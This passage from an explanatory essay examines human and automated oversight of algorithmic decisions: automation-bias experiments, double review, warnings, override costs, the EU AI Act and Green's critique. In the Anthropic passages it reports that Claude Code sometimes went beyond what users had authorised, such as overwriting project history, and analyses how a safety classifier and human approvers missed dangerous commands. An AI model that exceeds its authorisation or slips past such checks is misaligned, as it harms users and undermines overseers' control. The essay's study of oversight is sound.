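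Like the RisCanvi figure, the 97% could be entirely appropriate, because most commands are harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they don't approve everything they are shown. The comparison is imperfect, though, because users may reject a safe plan that isn't what they wanted.

Anthropic also planted errors in a study of 1,053 paid testers hired by a research firm. The testers knew it was a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, a wrong-acceptance rate of 86.4%. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits the idea that people stop reading after clicking "approve" many times.

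The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so a command that deleted everything wouldn't have touched anything they cared about. Developers working on their own code might be more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it used the study to justify replacing most permission requests with an automatic classifier that blocks risky commands. The classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice makes sense if people read more carefully when the stakes are higher, but the study had no high-stakes condition to test this.

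### Two reviewers and 100 errors

If one reviewer misses too many errors, an obvious response is to add another, and some laws require two people to confirm certain automated results. How much this helps depends on how often the second reviewer catches errors that the first one missed.

Suppose an automated system makes 100 errors and the first reviewer catches 50. If the second reviewer works independently and also catches half of the errors that reach her, she finds another 25 and leaves 25. If she looks less carefully because she sees that her colleague has approved each decision, she may catch only a tenth of the remaining 50, which leaves 45.

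The first reviewer may also relax if she knows that someone will check after her. If she catches 30 of 100 errors instead of 50, and the second reviewer catches a tenth of the remaining 70, 63 get through. A single reviewer who believed that no one would check after her would have let 50 through.

A second reviewer can do badly without deferring to anyone, because most of the errors that reach her are hard to catch. Suppose that half of the 100 errors are obvious and half are subtle, and that any reviewer catches 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. The first reviewer catches 45 + 5 = 50, as before, and leaves 5 obvious errors and 45 subtle ones. The second reviewer, who doesn't know what the first decided, catches 4.5 of each, which leaves 41 errors.

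| How the two reviewers work | First catches | Second catches | Errors left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independently, each catching half of what she sees | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Independently, but both miss subtle errors | 50 | 9 | 41 |
| The second relies on the first's approval | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| Each relies on the other | 30 | 7 | 63 |

An organisation that saw 41 or 45 errors get through would have trouble telling whether its second reviewers were deferring to the first or had the same blind spots. It could find out by hiding the first reviewer's decision from half of the second reviewers. If those who couldn't see it caught many more errors, deference would be the problem. If they did no better, the organisation would need second reviewers with different knowledge.

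Anthropic's experiment offers a rare measurement of how much people's mistakes overlap with the classifier's, because both judged the same commands separately. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers refused 6 of those 116, but would have refused about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's. Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. The testers never saw the classifier's verdicts, so deference can't explain why they added so little. They missed most dangerous commands of every kind, and an even larger share of the ones the classifier missed.

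Two people working side by side may not do much better than one. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone, all using automated aids. Crews were just as likely to miss problems that the aids failed to report, and to follow wrong directives that other information on the system contradicted. Both crew members could have checked that information. Perhaps each relied on the other to do so, or perhaps both found the aid equally convincing.

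### Which decisions get a second look

A second review can reduce only the errors it covers. In Allegheny County, a worker needed a supervisor's agreement to dismiss a call that the software had marked as mandatory, but could accept the mark without it. This rule protects children from a worker who wrongly dismisses a serious call. It does not protect a family that the software has marked by mistake, and it gives a busy worker a reason to let the mark stand.

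Cigna took a second look at a refused claim only if the patient asked for one. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, appealed after the company refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. An independent reviewer outside the company then read the records and found the test medically necessary. An outside reviewer doesn't have to contradict a colleague or defend an employer's policy, though one case can't show that outside reviewers are generally better.

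Automated reviewers have the same structural problem. In the early version of Anthropic's classifier, a quick filter flagged suspicious commands and a slower second stage re-examined only those. The second stage cut the share of harmless commands blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But it could only release flagged commands, not catch those the filter had missed, so it also let more dangerous ones through. In a set of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what the user had authorised, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%.

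In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user had said or approved earlier as permission. For instance, a user who asked Claude Code to tidy up some proposed changes had not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A human second reviewer can make the same mistake when a colleague's signature covers only part of the decision she is reviewing.

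## Ways to make human review catch more errors

A remedy has to address why a reviewer lets errors stand. A reviewer who never looks at the evidence needs an easier way to check it or a better reason to do so. One who sees the mistake but lets it stand needs to face fewer bad consequences for disagreeing. Some remedies make reviewers reject more correct decisions as well as more wrong ones, so a test should also count the correct decisions that reviewers overturn.

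### Judging the case first

A reviewer who sees the automated decision before the evidence may *anchor* on it, starting from that decision and adjusting too little. One remedy is to have her commit to her own answer before seeing the system's. Agudo and colleagues tested this remedy in two experiments with simulated criminal cases.

In the first, 150 people in Spain each read three cases with seven witness statements, which all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. An invented AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Participants could confirm its rating or change it to high, medium or low. In the third case, the AI's rating contradicted the witness statements. About half of the participants gave their own judgment before seeing the AI's rating, and the rest gave it afterwards.

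On that third case, 66% of the people who judged it before seeing the AI's rating were right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen the AI's mistake. This advantage largely disappeared once the first group saw the rating and had to confirm or change it. Only 43% of them then gave the right answer, against 34% of the other group at the same step, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. At least 17 of the 49 people who had initially judged the case correctly must have abandoned their answer.

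Ten of the 74 people who judged before seeing the AI's rating adopted it outright, compared with 15 of the 76 who saw it first. Another 32 of the 74 ended on "medium", which was also wrong. The 14% wrong-acceptance rate in this group therefore misses most of the harm, because it leaves out people who moved only partway towards the AI's wrong rating.

The second experiment, with 260 Spanish speakers, used clearer statements and nine cases, three of which the AI got wrong. Again, judging first made people's own judgments more accurate, but 21% of the people who did so still accepted at least one of the AI's three errors, compared with 24% of the others. Only about three in ten people in each group got all three of these cases right when they confirmed or changed the AI's rating.

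Other researchers have had better results, and Agudo and colleagues describe two of their experiments. In one by Buçinca and colleagues, on choosing healthier meals, people who answered first followed fewer of an AI's mistakes. In the other, by Green and Chen, on predicting defendants' behaviour, answering first gave the most accurate predictions. Sterz and colleagues mention that answering first can also make users like a system less.

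Having people judge a case before they see the AI's answer may do more good if someone else uses their first judgment. Agudo and colleagues suggest letting the person decide, using the AI as a second opinion, and sending disagreements to an auditor or committee. In their first experiment, this would have sent the AI's mistake to a third party for at least the 49 people who had judged that case correctly. But on the two cases where the AI was right, 48 of the 74 people who judged first got at least one wrong, and each of them would have triggered at least one needless referral.

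The analysis of the confirm-or-change step covers only the AI's mistakes, so it doesn't show whether judging first makes people overturn more of the AI's correct ratings.

### Warning reviewers about errors

Under the checking rule, a reviewer checks more when she believes errors are more likely. A warning is an easy way to strengthen that belief, and it led people to check more in the hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues. Vicente and Matute (2026) tested in three experiments whether warnings also lead people to accept fewer errors (*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*).

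Participants classified pictures of invented tissue samples as diseased or healthy, depending on whether most of the cells were dark or light. An AI gave a recommendation on each of 60 samples. It was wrong on all ten samples of one type, which had a 60 to 40 majority, and right on the other 50. There were only two possible answers, so the error rate on those ten samples is also the wrong-acceptance rate. Participants then classified more samples without the AI.

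| Experiment | What participants read about the AI | Errors on the ten samples with wrong advice | Errors on the same type of sample without the AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First (175 students) | 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| | 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| | Nothing about its accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| Second (198 people online) | AI systems can be biased and make mistakes | About 17% | About 14% |
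| | No warning | About 30% | About 28% |
| Third (243 people online) | The same warning | 32% | 15% |
| | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| | The same warning, but no AI at any stage | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute's first experiment doesn't establish that emphasising an AI's errors protects people better than emphasising its accuracy, although they conclude that it does. The averages point that way, but the gap between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups wasn't statistically significant. The only significant difference between groups was between "20% wrong" and no information, and only in the second half of the samples with wrong advice. This isn't evidence that "20% wrong" works better than "80% correct", even though "80% correct" didn't clearly work better than no information.

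The group with the lowest opinion of the AI didn't accept the fewest errors, which doesn't fit a simple version of the checking rule either. When asked afterwards how often the AI had been wrong, people who had read "80% correct" estimated 35%, those who had read "20% wrong" estimated 27%, and those who had read nothing estimated 22%. The true figure was 17%. Perhaps a warning works mainly by reminding people to check.

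A general warning nearly halved the errors in the second experiment but made no significant difference in the third, which used the same task and warning. People working without the AI made errors on only 4% of these samples, so the AI caused most of the mistakes in both the warned and unwarned groups. The warning may have helped more once the AI was turned off. At that point, only the unwarned group differed significantly from people who had never used the AI, but the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other.

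The warnings did no visible harm in this task. In the first experiment, participants handled the AI's correct recommendations equally well whatever they had read, but most of those samples were so easy that almost nobody got them wrong. On harder cases, a warning could well make people reject good advice. Vicente and Matute cite a study by Gaba and colleagues in which people who read a warning about bias were less likely to trust a model that was fair.

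Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that people who see a system's mistakes during training become better at spotting them later. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) reviews research finding that training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. Green is also sceptical about explanations, which can increase people's trust in a recommendation even when it is wrong.

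### The price of disagreeing

Making correction as easy as acceptance should help reviewers who leave errors in place to save work. In the most direct test, by Beck and colleagues, one-click rejection led people to reject more figures, both correct and incorrect, without improving people's overall accuracy. Easier correction seems to affect how often people reject figures more than how well they identify the wrong ones.

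Changing a decision on screen is often the easiest part of overriding it. In Catalonia, a prison official who changes a RisCanvi rating needs a second person to validate the change, as Agudo and colleagues explain. Green mentions agencies that require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides, and says researchers still need to evaluate both practices. Such rules may stop careless overrides, but they also give a reviewer a reason to leave an error alone. Sterz and colleagues warn that people may not override a system if they know they must file a report afterwards and think they can't explain themselves well.

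Requiring reviewers to justify only their overrides discourages overriding, and a small extension of the checking rule shows roughly how much. Suppose that wrongly keeping a decision and wrongly overriding it would each cost $10, and that writing a justification takes $2 worth of the reviewer's time. If she must justify only overrides, she should override only when she is more than 60% sure that the decision is wrong. The threshold is 50% if she must justify both choices or neither. If each mistake would cost $100, the one-sided rule raises the threshold only to 51%. The rule would therefore mostly leave errors uncorrected in minor cases, unless the reviewer also fears having her reasons read.

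Requiring reviewers to give reasons whether they agree or disagree with the system removes this bias, but they may still be tempted to write "the system recommended it". The closest test of requiring reasons for agreement is Duolingo's revised instructions, which required proctors to have independent evidence before upholding an alert. Proctors then rejected more alerts, both false and genuine. In the hiring experiment, telling reviewers that they were responsible and would have to explain their decisions did not make them check more.

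### Hidden approvals and planted errors

The natural way to reduce deference to colleagues is to hide earlier approvals. A reviewer who doesn't know that two people have approved a decision can't take their word for it or worry about contradicting them. None of the experiments described so far tested this on people reviewing the same automated decision. Venerina and colleagues found a large gap between what people said in front of a group and what they wrote down, which suggests that privacy would remove some of the pressure to agree. But hiding earlier verdicts may not be enough. The testers in Anthropic's study never saw the automatic classifier's verdicts, and they still caught very few of the commands it had missed.

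Hiding approvals also deprives the second reviewer of useful evidence when the earlier reviewers were careful, so the organisation has to do a full second check on every decision. The effect on correct decisions depends on what happens when the reviewers disagree. If each wrongly rejects 5% of correct decisions, their mistakes are unrelated, and either can override alone, they will together overturn nearly 10%. Sending disagreements to a third person would reduce that number but add more work.

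An organisation can test these measures by planting errors among real cases, as Duolingo and Anthropic did to measure vigilance. Neither tested whether reviewers become more careful when they expect planted errors, but the checking rule suggests they might. If one real decision in 100 is wrong and a check costs $0.50, checking is worthwhile only when a mistake costs more than $50. Adding four planted errors to every 100 real decisions raises the chance of error to about 5% and lowers the threshold to about $10, provided that missing a planted error costs the reviewer as much as missing a real one.

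Planted errors are an imperfect way to measure reviewers. If a reviewer misses 8 of 20 planted errors, her long-run miss rate could plausibly be from 19% to 64%, so a manager shouldn't rank individuals on so few cases. The planted errors also have to resemble the real ones. People in the experiment by Beck and colleagues missed far more broken reporting rules than swapped digits, so a test made up of swapped digits would overstate how many real errors everyone catches. Reviewers could also pass a test that counts only missed errors by rejecting anything slightly odd.

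Some designers try to reduce the number of decisions people review. Sterz and colleagues describe systems that produce a set of possible answers, which contains the right one with a chosen probability. The system acts alone if the set has only one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. On certain tasks, people who chose from such a set were more accurate. Reviewers can focus on doubtful cases this way, but they don't see the cases where the system's only answer is wrong.

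### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act obliges providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As Sterz and colleagues set out, the person overseeing the system must be able to:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies;
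- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system safely.

These requirements apply as far as they are "appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances". Article 26 also requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. None of this is binding yet for most systems the Act calls high-risk. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

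Article 14's clause on automation bias is unusual because it names a psychological tendency. Sterz and colleagues find it out of place among the more technical requirements, since fatigue, low motivation and other biases can also impair a reviewer's judgment. Making reviewers aware of the bias may achieve little. Vicente and Matute tested a general warning, roughly what a provider might put on a screen to comply. It worked in one experiment but made no significant difference in the next while the AI was on. Article 14 also sets no limit on how often reviewers may accept wrong outputs. Sterz and colleagues expect technical standards and courts to settle what "effective" means.

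For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, Article 14 bars a deployer from acting on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

The face-matching experiment by Carragher and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much a second reviewer helps. Participants kept about 44% of the system's wrong verdicts, so two people deciding independently would both confirm about 19% of them. The true share is probably higher, because faces that fool one person are likely to fool another. The published averages also imply that participants rejected about 7% of correct verdicts, so requiring two people to confirm each verdict would block about 13% of the correct ones. The benefit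 also depends on the second person not seeing the first one's answer. If she sees it, her review may add little.

### Sorting duties by risk

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, so no reviewer has to look for the many small mistakes a low-risk system can make. The checking rule mostly supports limiting the requirement this way. Suppose a system makes a million decisions a year, one in ten is wrong, and each error costs somebody $1. The errors would cost $100,000, but checking every decision at $0.50 would cost $500,000. Requiring a person to approve each decision would also create the conditions in which reviewers stop reading, as Anthropic's testers did after dozens of requests.

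When many small errors go uncorrected, reviewers can check a random sample of decisions. Checking 1,000 would cost $500 and turn up about 100 errors, probably enough to reveal a common fault that the developer could fix for everyone. Errors in the unchecked decisions would still stand, which is acceptable only if the losses are small and don't keep falling on the same people.

Sorting systems by risk has a second limitation. The law classifies a system by the harm it could do to the people it affects, but a reviewer responds to how serious the loss feels to her. A strict legal category doesn't make her fiftieth case of the afternoon feel important. Even if it did, the experiments on stakes give little reason to expect that this alone would help her see the error.

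### Whether to rely on reviewers at all

Green thinks governments shouldn't count on individual reviewers. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that people keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. He argues that people can't reliably do what any of these policies expect, and that the policies make matters worse by giving a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a doubtful algorithm because a person will check it, then blame that person when it fails.

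Green's example is a wrongful arrest in Detroit that followed a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said the technology hadn't failed, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators could have done better, but Green holds the police leadership and the vendors more responsible because they chose to put such a system into use.

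He also finds a contradiction in a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges consult a risk score when sentencing. The court upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But if a score may never change a sentence, consulting it is pointless, and if it may change one, the judge's independent discretion can't be the safeguard against the score's errors.

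Green proposes *institutional oversight* instead, in two stages. First, an agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision at all, and show evidence that the planned human review works. The agency would test the review on members of the public, then on the staff who would use the system, and keep monitoring the staff after launch. Second, the public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Green would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by the police.

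The strongest evidence against Green's pessimism about human oversight comes from Allegheny County, where hotline workers resisted many wrong scores. Green acknowledges this case but cites a larger body of research in which people made decisions worse by overriding algorithms. Sterz and colleagues consider the evidence mixed and reply that nobody should dismiss human oversight before working out what makes it effective. They argue that it can work if the reviewer meets their four conditions (power, knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions). They add that oversight can be more or less effective, but do not specify how effective it must be in a given situation.

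Their four conditions help diagnose a failure. The doctors at Cigna who saw no patient records lacked knowledge, which an appeal to their conscience would not have given them. But a manager can easily believe that all four conditions hold when they don't. Duolingo's proctors were trained, had the video in front of them and could reject any alert, yet they upheld half of the fake ones. Only a test with known errors revealed that, and Green wants agencies to test before launch. His demand for evidence is compatible with the four conditions and seems more urgent, though an agency still needs some case-by-case review if some of its algorithm's errors show up only in the details of a case.

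The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025, published as *TechDispatch #2/2025*) borrows its definition of oversight from Sterz and colleagues but spends much of its length on flawed assumptions. One is that reviewers have real authority. When England's exam regulator used an algorithm to set grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and the external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Another flawed assumption is that automation doesn't influence human judgment. The paper cites a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with an AI's suggestions and became significantly less accurate when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their experience.

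The EDPS recommends giving reviewers enough time, training and decent working conditions, and supporting them with audits, sampling and feedback from the people affected. It also says that organisations should not use reviewers as someone to blame when a system fails. Its most demanding proposal is that where staff rely heavily on a system that only makes recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is making the decisions and set up effective oversight on that basis, even though a person signs each one.
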